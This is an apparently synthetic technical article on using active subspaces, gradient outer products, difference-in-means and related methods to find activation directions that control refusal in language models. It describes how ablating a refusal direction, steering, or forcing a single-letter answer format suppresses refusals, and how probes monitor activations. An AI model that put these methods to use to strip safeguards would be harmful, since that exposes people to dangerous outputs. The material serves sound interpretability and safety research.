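# Finding behavior-controlling subspaces of model activations with global sensitivity methods

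## Activations, output scores and what it means for a direction to control behavior

Sensitivity analysis studies how a function's output depends on its inputs. Engineers use it to learn which of a computer simulation's many parameters affect the result and which they can ignore. *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces* (Constantine and Diaz, 2015) lists applications from aerospace design to the spread of Ebola, with between 5 and 100 inputs. Language models pose the same problem on a larger scale. Between the prompt and the reply, a model computes vectors with thousands of entries, and a behavior that matters for safety, such as refusing to help with a crime, may depend on only a few directions in the space of these vectors. Someone who knew those directions could monitor them for warning signs, or shift the vectors along them to change what the model does.

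Engineers developed active subspaces and variance-based indices for this kind of search, while machine learning researchers more often use gradient attribution and causal patching. No published study appears to have applied all four methods to the same safety behavior, so a comparison has to rely on separate experiments and, in places, on inference from the mathematics.

### From tokens to activations

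A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Most current models are transformers, which pass the tokens through a stack of layers. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the model first turns token number $i$ into a vector $x_i^{(1)}$, its embedding. Each layer $l$ then makes two additions to that vector:

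$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

The attention step (Attn) brings in information from the tokens up to and including position $i$. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on one position at a time. Both steps add their outputs to the vector, so the vector at any layer is the embedding plus the outputs of all the steps so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into one number per vocabulary token, called the token's logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

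An activation is the vector of numbers a model computes at one layer and one token position. It has several thousand entries in the models studied in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026), which have roughly 8 to 12 billion parameters. These entries locate a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, just as two coordinates locate a point on a map. A direction in that space usually combines many coordinates. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites a range of evidence that models encode features as directions or small subspaces at arbitrary angles to the coordinate axes, so searching the coordinates one by one may miss these features.

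### Turning a behavior into a number

A sensitivity analysis measures how a single number depends on its inputs. Constantine and Diaz ask the analyst to choose this number, the quantity of interest, and to state how the inputs vary. Their methods also require the quantity to have a derivative. Refusal is something a reader recognizes in a whole reply, so the analyst has to substitute a numerical output score for it. A suitable score is differentiable with respect to an activation and rises and falls with the behavior.

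The cheapest choice looks at the first token of the reply. One takes the logit of a word that opens refusals and subtracts the logit of a word that opens compliant answers. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) pools eight words on each side, among them "Sorry" and "unable" against "Sure" and "Step". Arditi and colleagues use a close relative, the log-odds that the first token belongs to a set $\mathcal{R}$ of refusal openers:

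$$\log \sum_{t \in \mathcal{R}} p_t \;-\; \log \sum_{t \notin \mathcal{R}} p_t .$$

Either version takes one run of the model, with no reply to generate, and ordinary backpropagation supplies its derivative.

How well a first-token score tracks refusal depends on the model. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) counted first tokens in tens of thousands of replies to questions about weapons and hacking. For Llama-3.1-8B, the token "I" opened 99.5% of refusals and 1.7% of other replies. But in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) scored the smaller Llama-3.2-3B by the log-probability of "I can't" and found it low even for prompts that the model refused. The word that declines can also come several tokens into a reply. In ten refusals that *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) traces token by token, "sorry" comes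 third and the declining word, such as "cannot", comes seventh. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave opinion-survey questions to older chat models. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the option with the highest first-token probability differed from the option in the written answer in 66.2% of cases, partly because the model went on to refuse, compared with 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. An analyst should therefore check a first-token score against full replies from the model being studied.

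One can instead score a whole answer. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, use the mean log-likelihood per token. For an answer whose tokens are $y_1, \dots, y_n$, following a prompt $x$, this is

$$L = \frac{\log P(y_1 \mid x) + \log P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \dots + \log P(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})}{n}.$$

The difference between this quantity for a refusing answer and for a complying one is again differentiable, because the analyst fixes the text in advance and every term is a direct output of the model. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024) argues for scores of this type, computed on chat-like prompts, and gives an example of a misleading multiple-choice test. A model steered toward accepting correction chose "Yes, I authorize this change", but when the options were removed,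 it replied that it could not change its tone without authorization. The weakness of the likelihood score is that it covers only the answers someone thought to write down. Pres and colleagues used Llama 2 to score continuations written by GPT-4, and they list the possible mismatch between the two models as a limitation.

The third choice is to let the model reply and have a second model rate the text. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) prompts the second model for a number from 0 (a complete refusal) to 100 (a direct answer). Such judges can agree closely with human readers. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), Anthropic's Sonnet 4 reached an F1 score of 0.998 (1 means no errors) against a researcher's refusal labels. Gao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.927 between a panel of three judges and human raters on 180 replies.

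A judge's rating has no usable derivative, though. A model writes a reply by choosing one discrete token after another, and a very small change to an activation either leaves every choice the same or flips one of them. Algorithms such as REINFORCE instead sample replies and favor the choices that led to high ratings, a noisy substitute for a gradient. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes one steering adapter trained this way and another trained through an ordinary logit. Neither moved the output as intended, and the tests were too small to show much about which training signal is better. A judge can also miss a change in probabilities that has not yet changed the text. When Pres and colleagues steered a model toward short-sighted choices, it gave a far-sighted reply, so the steering seemed to have failed. Yet at the deciding token, "latter" and "immediate"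 each had a probability of 0.39, whereas without steering "immediate" was not among the ten most likely tokens.

Active subspaces and gradient attribution need derivatives, so they must use a logit margin or a likelihood as the score. Variance-based indices and causal patching need only the score's value, so in principle they can use a judge, but each evaluation then requires generating a full reply. It is sensible to search with a score that takes little compute and then check the result on judged replies. Arditi and colleagues did roughly this when they chose their direction by first-token log-odds and then tested it on complete answers.

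### Steering, ablation and monitoring

Once a candidate direction is in hand there are three things to do with it. Steering adds a multiple of the direction $v$ to the activation $h$ while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v .$$

The strength $\alpha$ must be chosen carefully. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) found in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* that large multipliers degraded the text. A comparison between two directions also means little if one disturbs the model more than the other. Sadeghi and Becker therefore measure how far each intervention shifts the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences, and compare directions only at an equal shift.

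Ablation removes a component or direction from the activations, by setting it to zero or to an average. For a direction $\hat r$ of length one, the zeroing version is

$$h' = h - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} h .$$

Arditi and colleagues apply this at every layer and every token position, so that no later layer can write the direction back in. Monitoring computes a reading such as $w^{\top}h$ without changing the run, and compares it with a threshold to detect a behavior or a property of the input. A classifier trained on activations for this purpose is called a probe.

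### Sensitive, varying and informative directions

"This direction controls refusal" can mean several things, which we can distinguish with an invented example. Suppose an activation has only three coordinates, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the output score is $3a + b$. On ordinary prompts, suppose $a$ is always near 1, $b$ varies for reasons unrelated to harm, and $c$ is high when the request is harmful and low otherwise.

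The score is most *sensitive* to $a$, changing by 3 for a unit step along it. But $a$ does not *vary* in ordinary use, so all the differences in score between prompts come from $b$. $c$ is *informative*, since it reveals the label perfectly, but it has no effect on the score. An engineer would choose $a$ to steer, $b$ to explain why the score differs between prompts, and $c$ to detect harmful requests.

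Real activations contain all of these. Makelov and colleagues call a direction like $a$ "dormant" because it could change the output but does not differ between the prompts being compared. They call a direction like $c$ "causally disconnected" because it differs between the prompts but no later part of the model uses it. A disconnected direction is easy to construct inside an MLP layer. The layer's hidden activation affects the rest of the model only through one matrix, so any direction that this matrix maps to zero is disconnected.

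A direction that represents a concept more often has a weak effect on the output than no effect at all. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) measured how strongly the next-token predictions of four models respond when activations move along directions that represent 50 concepts. Directions taken from trained probes had 37.6% more effect than random directions, while directions from a simple difference of averages had 90.4% more. Most of what makes a probe accurate therefore seems to have little effect on the output.

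### The standard baseline

That difference of averages is the direction every other method has to beat. Let $D_{+}$ be a set of prompts that show the behavior and $D_{-}$ a set that do not, and let $h(x)$ be the activation at a chosen layer and position. The difference-in-means direction is

$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{+}|}\sum_{x \in D_{+}} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{-}|}\sum_{x \in D_{-}} h(x).$$

Panickssery and colleagues compute the vector from pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the answer letter for the behavior and the other with the letter for its opposite. Subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's cancels most of what the prompts share. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations during a run is called contrastive activation addition. The method needs no gradients, and Panickssery and colleagues report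 that computing one vector takes under five minutes on a single GPU.

For refusal, Arditi and colleagues averaged activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, which gave one candidate direction for each layer and each token position between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. They considered only candidates that made the model refuse harmless instructions when added and barely changed its predictions on harmless instructions when ablated. From these, they chose the one whose ablation most reduced the log-odds of refusal on held-out harmful instructions. In 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, ablating the chosen direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful instructions, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones.

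The formula for $r$ uses activations and labels but not the model's output. It finds a direction that is informative on average, but whether the model is also sensitive to that direction depends on the selection step and on chance. The formula also ignores how widely the activations spread within each group. Both gaps are reasons to consider a method that uses the output from the start.

### Local and global sensitivity

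A local measure of sensitivity describes the effect of a small change at one input. A global measure, in the usage of Constantine and Diaz, describes the response over a range of inputs, weighted by a stated distribution. The two can lead to opposite conclusions. For example, suppose $f(x) = x^2$, with $x$ distributed uniformly between −1 and 1. The slope is zero at $x = 0$, so a local analysis there would show that $x$ has no effect, even though the slope is 2 at $x = 1$. The average slope is also zero, because the positive and negative slopes cancel, so a common global measure averages the square of the slope, which is 4/3 here.

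A single output score of a language model has one gradient at each activation, and so one direction of steepest change. A behavior measured by that score can depend on several directions only if the gradients from different prompts point different ways, and there is good reason to expect that they do. Shafran and Geva studied the sensitivity of the whole next-token distribution, which can be sensitive to many directions even at one input. In any one context, this sensitivity was concentrated in an effective 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model, or about 1% of the dimensions. But the directions changed with the context, and a direction that promoted a concept in one context could suppress it in another.

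The results therefore depend on the choice of prompts. An engineer can often set each input of a simulation freely within its range, but in ordinary use a model's activations come from prompts, so the prompt set defines their distribution. Habibi and colleagues accordingly analyzed a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts separately from harmful prompts alone. The mixture helps explain the model's broad policy, and the harmful set why it refuses some dangerous requests and grants others. The format of a question can also greatly affect refusal. Llama-3.1-8B mostly refused the open-ended versions of a set of hazardous multiple-choice questions. When Epifantsev and colleagues added an instruction to the multiple-choice versions to reply with a single letter, the probability of the refusal token fell from about 0.5 to about 0.05. An analyst who used only prompts in that format would have almost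 no refusal to explain.

Advocates of active subspaces average a matrix built from the gradients over the whole prompt set, and look for control in the few directions along which the score changes most. Advocates of variance-based (Sobol) indices count only variation that occurs under the stated distribution, and divide the score's variance among inputs or groups of inputs, including their interactions. Advocates of gradient attribution hold that one backward pass per prompt already gives a usable estimate of what each part of the model contributes, and takes little enough compute for very large models. Advocates of causal patching replace an activation with one from another run and check whether the output changes. They treat any gradient as a guess until they have seen that change.

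## The case for active subspaces

Ranking a function's inputs one by one can hide a simple structure. *Active Subspace Methods in Theory and Practice* (Constantine, Dow and Wang, 2013) gives the example $f(x_1, x_2) = \exp(0.7x_1 + 0.3x_2)$, with both inputs between −1 and 1. From the origin, a step of 0.1 raises the function from 1 to 1.0725 along $x_1$ and to 1.0305 along $x_2$. A variance-based analysis also ranks $x_1$ first. Yet the function depends only on the combination $0.7x_1 + 0.3x_2$ and is constant along the direction $(0.3, -0.7)$, so after a rotation of the axes it has a single input. Language models seem to encode many features at an angle to the coordinate axes, so similar rotations are worth looking for in their activations.

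The active subspace method uses gradients to find the rotation. In *Computing Active Subspaces with Monte Carlo*, Constantine and Gleich (2014) trace the method's name to Russi's doctoral thesis on simulations of chemical kinetics, and its central matrix to Samarov's earlier work on regression.

### The matrix C and its eigenvalues

Let $f$ be the output score and $x$ its input, a vector with $m$ entries drawn from a distribution $\rho$. The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ lists the slopes of $f$ along the $m$ coordinates at the point $x$. The method multiplies each gradient by its own transpose and averages the result over the distribution:

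$$C = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x)\,\nabla f(x)^{\top}\big].$$

This is an $m \times m$ matrix, which machine learning researchers call the average gradient outer product, or AGOP. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the average product of the slopes along coordinates $i$ and $j$. The diagonal entries are average squared slopes, which analysts also use on their own as a sensitivity measure. The off-diagonal entries show whether two slopes tend to be large together and, if so, whether they have the same sign. Choosing a rotation requires this information, which a ranking of single coordinates leaves out.

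$C$ is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. It therefore has $m$ perpendicular eigenvectors $w_1, \dots, w_m$ of length one, with eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_m \ge 0$. The central lemma of Constantine and colleagues gives these eigenvalues a meaning:

$$\lambda_i = w_i^{\top} C\, w_i = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\nabla f(x)^{\top} w_i\big)^2\Big].$$

The first equality holds because $C w_i = \lambda_i w_i$ and $w_i$ has length one. The second comes from moving the fixed vector $w_i$ inside the average. Since $\nabla f(x)^{\top} w_i$ is the slope of $f$ at $x$ in the direction $w_i$, each eigenvalue is the mean squared slope along its eigenvector. Constantine and Diaz note that an eigenvalue is zero exactly when $f$ is constant along its eigenvector.

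The active subspace of dimension $n$ is the span of the first $n$ eigenvectors. It is well defined only if there is an eigenvalue gap, $\lambda_n > \lambda_{n+1}$. The sum $\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_n$ is the mean squared length of the part of the gradient inside the subspace, and the remaining eigenvalues sum to the mean squared length of the part outside it. *Learning Where to Steer* (2026), which applies the method to the input noise of a generative model, proves that no other subspace of the same dimension captures more of the squared gradient. The active subspace is therefore an exact solution to the problem of finding the few directions along which small changes have the largest mean squared effect.

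A second result bounds the error in predicting $f$ from only the $n$ coordinates of $x$ inside the active subspace. If the prediction is the average of $f$ over the other coordinates, its mean squared error is at most a constant times $\lambda_{n+1} + \dots + \lambda_m$, where the constant depends on the distribution of the inputs. So if the discarded eigenvalues are small, the discarded directions have little effect on $f$.

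A large eigenvalue, however, does not guarantee a large effect on $f$. Suppose $f = x_1 + 0.01 \sin(1000\,x_2)$ with standard normal inputs. The second term never exceeds 0.01 in magnitude, but its slope is $10\cos(1000\,x_2)$, whose mean square is about 50. The mean squared slope along $x_1$ is only 1. The leading eigenvector therefore points along $x_2$, and $x_1$, which accounts for nearly all of the variation in $f$, comes second. If a language model's score is similarly rough at small scales, $C$ will give too much weight to the rough directions.

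### Functions of a few linear combinations

The strongest reason to expect a small active subspace is that many functions depend on their inputs only through a few linear combinations. Statisticians call these multi-index functions. They have the form

$$f(x) = h(A^{\top} x),$$

where $A$ has $m$ rows and $k$ columns, one column for each combination, and $h$ is any differentiable function of $k$ numbers. By the chain rule the gradient is $A\,\nabla h(A^{\top}x)$, which is always a combination of the columns of $A$. Substituting this into the definition of $C$ gives

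$$C = A\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla h\,\nabla h^{\top}\big]\,A^{\top}.$$

The matrix in the middle is only $k \times k$, so $C$ has rank at most $k$ however large $m$ is, and all eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues lie in the span of the columns of $A$. The rank is exactly $k$ when those columns are linearly independent and $h$ varies along every direction in its $k$-dimensional input space. When $k = 1$, as in the exponential function above, a single gradient recovers the direction, provided that the slope of $h$ is not zero at that point.

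Conversely, Constantine and colleagues prove that if all eigenvalues after the $n$-th are zero, two inputs with the same coordinates in the active subspace have the same value of $f$ and the same gradient. So only a few eigenvalues are nonzero exactly when $f$ depends on only a few combinations of the input variables.

A transformer's refusal score is unlikely to be exactly such a function, but the eigenvalues may still fall off quickly. *Active Subspace of Neural Networks* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) found this in VGG-19, an image classifier. With the network's loss as the output, a few dozen directions accounted for 95% of the eigenvalue sum at layers with up to tens of thousands of neurons. Replacing the later layers with a polynomial in the active coordinates cut the number of parameters by a factor of up to 24. This is good evidence that the later layers needed few directions,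 although the method also allows retraining of the whole smaller network, which can make up for what the projection lost. The evidence is only suggestive for language models, because it comes from an image classifier with ten classes.

### A direction that the average gradient misses

The squaring in $C$ matters most when slopes change sign. Let $x$ have three independent standard normal entries, let $a = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, and let

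$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a \cdot x)^2, \qquad \nabla f(x) = (a \cdot x)\,a.$$

Every gradient is a multiple of $a$. At $x = (1, 2, 5)$ the product $a \cdot x$ is 2.2, so the gradient is $(1.32, 1.76, 0)$. At the opposite point the gradient is $(-1.32, -1.76, 0)$. Such pairs are equally likely, and the average gradient is therefore exactly zero. The outer products do not cancel, because both signs square to the same matrix:

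$$C = \mathbb{E}\big[(a \cdot x)^2\big]\,a a^{\top} = a a^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 & 0 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The average of $(a \cdot x)^2$ equals the squared length of $a$, which is $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$. The eigenvalues of this matrix are 1, 0 and 0, and the eigenvector for the eigenvalue 1 is $a$, so the method recovers the only direction that affects the output.

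Difference-in-means would also fail here. High-scoring inputs lie far from the origin on both sides, so their mean is zero, and so is the mean of the low-scoring inputs. The difference between the two means is only sampling noise.

The example also shows a limit of active subspaces for steering. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, since $-a$ satisfies the same equation as $a$. Neither sign works as a fixed steering direction here, because a small step along $+a$ raises the score where $a \cdot x$ is positive and lowers it where $a \cdot x$ is negative. *Learning Where to Steer* points out that the active subspace is dominant on average and does not give the direction of ascent at a particular point. Finding that direction requires the gradient at that point.

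### Functions without an active subspace

The squared length of the input, $f(x) = \lVert x \rVert^2$, is Constantine and Diaz's example of a function with no active subspace. Its gradient is $2x$, and with standard normal inputs

$$C = 4\,\mathbb{E}\big[x x^{\top}\big] = 4I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. For inputs spread uniformly between −1 and 1, the factor is 4/3 instead of 4. Either way, all eigenvalues are equal and every direction is an eigenvector. The function depends on only one number, the distance from the origin, but that number is not a linear combination of the inputs. In three dimensions with normal inputs, the best prediction from a single direction leaves two thirds of the variance unexplained, whichever direction one picks.

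A computer will still return leading eigenvectors for this function, because the eigenvalues of an estimated $C$ are never exactly equal. Sampling noise determines these eigenvectors, but an analyst can't tell that from the vectors alone and has to check the eigenvalues too. How large a gap between eigenvalues must be to be meaningful depends on the number of gradients, which the section "What a stable estimate costs" discusses.

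Constantine and colleagues warn that if a function changes only in a small region, random samples may miss that region, and the sampled gradients then do not reveal the true directions. Their extreme case is a step function in many dimensions. A safety behavior can have the same problem. If a model refuses one rare kind of request and the score is flat elsewhere, a general set of prompts will produce many tiny gradients and hardly any informative ones. A logit margin helps somewhat because it does not flatten out near 0 and 1 as a probability does, but the prompts must still include requests near the refusal boundary.

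### The recipe for a transformer

To apply the method inside a network, Cui and colleagues split the network at a layer. The part before the split turns the original input into an activation. The part after it is the function $f$, which turns the activation into an output. For a language model, the steps are as follows.

1. Choose a layer, a token position and an output score. For a score based on the first token of the reply, the natural position is the last token of the prompt.
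2. Run the model on each of $N$ prompts, and backpropagate from the score to obtain its gradient $g_i$ with respect to the activation at the chosen place.
3. Stack the gradients as the rows of a matrix $G$ with $N$ rows and one column for each entry of the activation. The estimate of $C$ is then $\hat{C} = G^{\top}G/N$.
4. Take the singular value decomposition of $G/\sqrt{N}$, which writes the matrix as a rotation, a scaling and another rotation. The right singular vectors are the eigenvectors of $\hat{C}$, and the squared singular values are its eigenvalues.
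5. Keep the leading vectors, and check how much of the gradient they capture on prompts that played no part in finding them.

The decomposition in step 4 avoids forming $\hat{C}$, which would have about 17 million entries for a 4,096-dimensional activation. It resembles principal component analysis (PCA) of the gradients, but the mean has to stay in, whereas standard PCA software subtracts it first. If the score were exactly linear in the activation, every gradient would be the same vector, and subtracting the mean would remove the only direction that affects the score. Cui and colleagues note that PCA of the activations themselves instead finds the directions in which the data vary most, and that moving along these need not change the output.

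One backward pass yields the gradients at every layer and position, so an analyst can compute a separate $C$ for each with few extra model runs. Each matrix describes only the influence that passes through one layer and position. Attention in later layers can carry information from earlier tokens directly to the output, and a $C$ computed at the last token leaves out that path. With 100 prompts, $\hat{C}$ has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues whatever the model does, so a low rank is informative only when far fewer directions than prompts capture most of the gradient on new prompts.

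Gao and colleagues followed almost exactly these steps on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The prompts asked whether a behavior in a given setting was taboo, normal or expected, with A, B and C as the possible answers. The score was the logit of one letter minus the logit of another, and the activation came from the last position before the answer, about three quarters of the way through the layers. They used at most 64 training prompts for each of three contrasts between labels. They tried subspace dimensions of 2, 4, 8 and 16, and chose the smallest that captured at least 90% of the squared gradient on validation prompts. Cui and colleagues instead kept enough eigenvectors to reach 95% of the eigenvalue sum, a rule that needs no validation prompts but is easier to satisfy by overfitting.

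The subspace depends on the score used to find it. If the score is a margin between letters, the subspace contains the directions that change which letter the model ranks higher, and these may have little to do with how the model treats taboos. Similarly, a margin between "Sorry" and "Sure" gives directions that shift the output between those two words, and the analyst still has to test them on full replies.

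### The distribution and the units

Constantine and Gleich assume that the inputs are independent and scaled to the same range. The parameters of a simulation can meet these assumptions, but the entries of an activation are correlated and have different ranges. Scaling affects which subspace the method finds, because a slope is a change per unit of input. For $f = x_1 + x_2$, the leading eigenvector gives equal weight to both inputs. If we record the second input in units ten times as large, the function becomes $x_1 + 10x_2'$, and the leading eigenvector points almost entirely along the second coordinate.

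In the previous section's example, with the invented score $3a + b$, $a$ was nearly constant across prompts, $b$ varied, and $c$ indicated whether a request was harmful without affecting the score. The gradient is $(3, 1, 0)$ everywhere, so $C$ has one nonzero eigenvalue, and its eigenvector points mostly along $a$. The prompts determine where the gradients are taken, but the slope along a direction contributes fully to $C$ even if no ordinary prompt moves the activation that way. This makes $C$ suitable for choosing steering directions, but not for explaining why ordinary prompts differ in score.

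There is a version of the method that corrects for this. Zahm and colleagues proposed it in 2020 for normally distributed inputs, and Musayeva and Binois (2024), in *Shared Active Subspace for Multivariate Vector-Valued Functions*, describe it in detail. It brings in the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the inputs and looks for vectors $v$ that satisfy

$$C\,v = \mu\,\Sigma^{-1} v.$$

This amounts to rescaling the inputs so that they vary equally in all directions, finding the active subspace there, and translating the result back. If $a$ and $b$ are uncorrelated, the solution for the score $3a + b$ is proportional to $(3\sigma_a^2, \sigma_b^2, 0)$, where $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ are their variances. As $\sigma_a^2$ shrinks toward zero, the vector turns toward the $b$ axis. In a language model, though, $\Sigma$ has millions of entries, and a few hundred prompts do not determine it, so the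 correction adds a new estimation problem.

### Normalized gradients and several scores

Gao and colleagues changed the standard recipe only by dividing each gradient by its length before stacking. The matrix is then the average of $gg^{\top}/\lVert g \rVert^2$, its eigenvalues add up to 1, and each eigenvalue is the mean squared cosine of the angle between the gradient and the corresponding eigenvector. Every prompt counts equally, whereas in the original matrix a prompt whose gradient is ten times as long as another's counts a hundred times as much.

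Normalizing the gradients can reverse the result. Suppose nine prompts have the gradient $(0, 1)$ and one has the gradient $(10, 0)$. Without normalization, the eigenvalues are 10 for the first coordinate and 0.9 for the second, so a single prompt determines the leading direction. With normalization they are 0.1 and 0.9, and the second coordinate leads. Musayeva and Binois reject normalization because the lengths of the gradients help determine the active subspace. That is right if the aim is to find the directions in which the score can change most. If the aim is to control a behavior on most prompts, there is a case for normalizing, because otherwise a few unusually sensitive prompts may determine the leading directions. For a multi-index function, the choice affects only the order of the eigenvectors and their directions within the subspace, because every gradient lies in the span of $A$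 regardless of its length.

One score is often not enough, since an analyst might want the directions that control several refusal phrases or all three answer letters. The simplest solution is to compute $C$ for each score and add the matrices. The sum equals $\mathbb{E}[J^{\top}J]$, where $J$ is the Jacobian, whose rows are the gradients of the scores. In practice, the analyst stacks the gradients of all the scores in one tall matrix before the decomposition. On five optimization problems, Musayeva and Binois compared this sum with more elaborate ways of combining the scores, and in most cases the sum was enough to find the best shared subspace.

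Averaging the scores' gradients first is riskier because they can cancel. The margins A minus B, B minus C and C minus A always sum to zero, so their average gradient is zero at every prompt, however large the individual gradients are. For the same reason, the three gradients at one prompt span at most two dimensions. But a score with a larger scale dominates a sum of matrices, so the analyst has to put the scores in comparable units.

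### Fitting a predictor first

All of this requires a score that we can differentiate through the model, but sometimes we only have labels, such as a judge's verdict on each reply or a list of which prompts are harmful. Statisticians have the same problem in regression, where the true function is unknown, so they fit a model to the data and use the fitted model's gradients instead. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022) turned this into an iterative algorithm, the Recursive Feature Machine (RFM). *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) applied RFM to the activations of language models.

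The data are $n$ activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$, taken at the last token of each prompt, and labels $y_i$ that are 1 if the prompt shows the concept and 0 if it does not. The algorithm needs a kernel, a function that measures how similar two activations are. Beaglehole and colleagues use a version of the Laplace kernel:

$$K_M(x, z) = \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{L}\sqrt{(x - z)^{\top} M\,(x - z)}\Big).$$

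The bandwidth $L$ sets how quickly similarity falls off with distance, and the matrix $M$ sets which differences count toward that distance. If $M$ is the identity, all directions count equally. If $M$ gives a direction zero weight, two activations that differ only in that direction count as identical.

The first step is kernel ridge regression. It builds a predictor as a weighted sum of similarities to the training activations,

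$$\hat f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, K_M(x, x_i), \qquad \alpha = \big(K_M(X, X) + \mu I\big)^{-1} y,$$

where $K_M(X, X)$ is the table of similarities between all pairs of training activations. With $\mu = 0$ the predictor reproduces every training label exactly, and a larger $\mu$ trades some of that accuracy for a smoother function. The second step replaces $M$ with the gradient outer-product matrix of the predictor:

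$$M \leftarrow \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla \hat f(x_i)\,\nabla \hat f(x_i)^{\top}.$$

The algorithm starts with $M = I$ and repeats the two steps a fixed number of times. In the first round, the predictor weights all directions equally, and its gradients show which ones helped to predict the labels. The new $M$ stretches space along those directions, so the next predictor depends on them more. The algorithm takes the leading eigenvectors of the final $M$ as concept directions. If each prompt has several labels, it averages the matrices over the labels.

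*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) describes this procedure as learning a linear map $W$ that transforms the activations before an ordinary kernel compares them. The update is $W \leftarrow \mathrm{AGOP}^{s/2}$. Setting $s = 1$ gives the algorithm above, and a larger $s$ exaggerates the differences between strong and weak directions.

The update carries a risk that becomes visible in the gradient of the kernel. For two different activations $x$ and $x_i$,

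$$\nabla_x K_M(x, x_i) = -\frac{K_M(x, x_i)}{L\,\sqrt{(x - x_i)^{\top} M (x - x_i)}}\; M\,(x - x_i).$$

The vector on the right is always $M$ times something. If $M$ gives a direction zero weight, no gradient can have a component along it, so the direction keeps zero weight in all later rounds. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) had to address this problem when starting the algorithm from the direction $w$ of a trained linear probe. The matrix $ww^{\top}$ has rank one, so every later $M$ would have had rank one too. Winninger mixed in the ten leading components of the activations' covariance and replaced the abrupt update with a moving average of old and new matrices. The section "How many directions control refusal" returns to the resulting subspaces.

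### Model gradients and predictor gradients

The eigenvectors from the transformer recipe and from an RFM solve the same equation for different functions. The recipe differentiates the part of the language model after the chosen layer, whereas an RFM differentiates a classifier that the analyst has fitted to stored activations. The later layers therefore affect the RFM's gradients only if the labels depend on the model's output. Beaglehole and colleagues state that they take the gradient of the predictor.

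For the score $3a + b$, a predictor fitted to the label "harmful" learns to use $c$, because $c$ reveals the label. The leading eigenvector of its matrix points along $c$, but adding this vector to an activation does not change the score, because the model gradient, $(3, 1, 0)$, is perpendicular to it. A predictor fitted to the score itself would use $b$, since $a$ hardly varies in the training data and so explains almost none of the differences between prompts. The same formula thus produces a vector mostly along $a$ from the model's gradients, along $b$ from the score predictor's gradients, and along $c$ from the label predictor's gradients.

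The gradient outer-product matrix can describe a classifier accurately but be a poor guide to the concept the classifier was trained to detect. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to recognize lipstick in photographs of faces, which it did with 90.79% accuracy, but the matrix was concentrated on the eyes. Accuracy fell by 3.66% when they replaced the lips in every test image with those of one person, and by 27.22% when they did the same with the eyes. The matrix correctly reflected the network's reliance on the eyes, but its eigenvectors would have misled anyone who took them to represent lipstick. An RFM fitted to activations can go wrong in the same way, since it may separate harmful from harmless prompts by their topic or wording.

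Winninger fit the predictor to labels marking whether a request was harmful, without using the model's decision to refuse. The directions that change the predictor fastest therefore may not be the ones that change the decision to refuse fastest, although Winninger assumes they are. Elsewhere in the paper, Winninger calls it unclear what exactly the subspace represents. Predictor directions may still control the model, since a model that refuses harmful requests has to use some representation of harm, but this has to be confirmed for each direction by intervening on the model.

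Predictor gradients have practical advantages. They work with any label, including a judge's rating of a whole reply, and they need no backward pass through the language model. They also draw on differences between real activations, so they are less likely to pick out a direction along which ordinary prompts never vary. This makes them a natural candidate for monitoring, but the argument for using them to find subspaces that control behavior is weaker.

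### When the predictor's matrix finds the right subspace

Even as a description of the labels, the matrix might be wrong, because the predictor is only an approximation. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, proved that under certain conditions the approximation is good enough. They consider labels of the form $y = h(Ux) + \text{noise}$, where $U$ has $r$ perpendicular rows of length one. The span of those rows is the central subspace, the set of directions on which the labels depend. The theorem covers one round of kernel ridge regression, with no repetition. As the dimension $d$ grows, the angle between the span of the $r$ leading eigenvectors and the central subspace shrinks to zero, with probability approaching 1. The main conditions are these:

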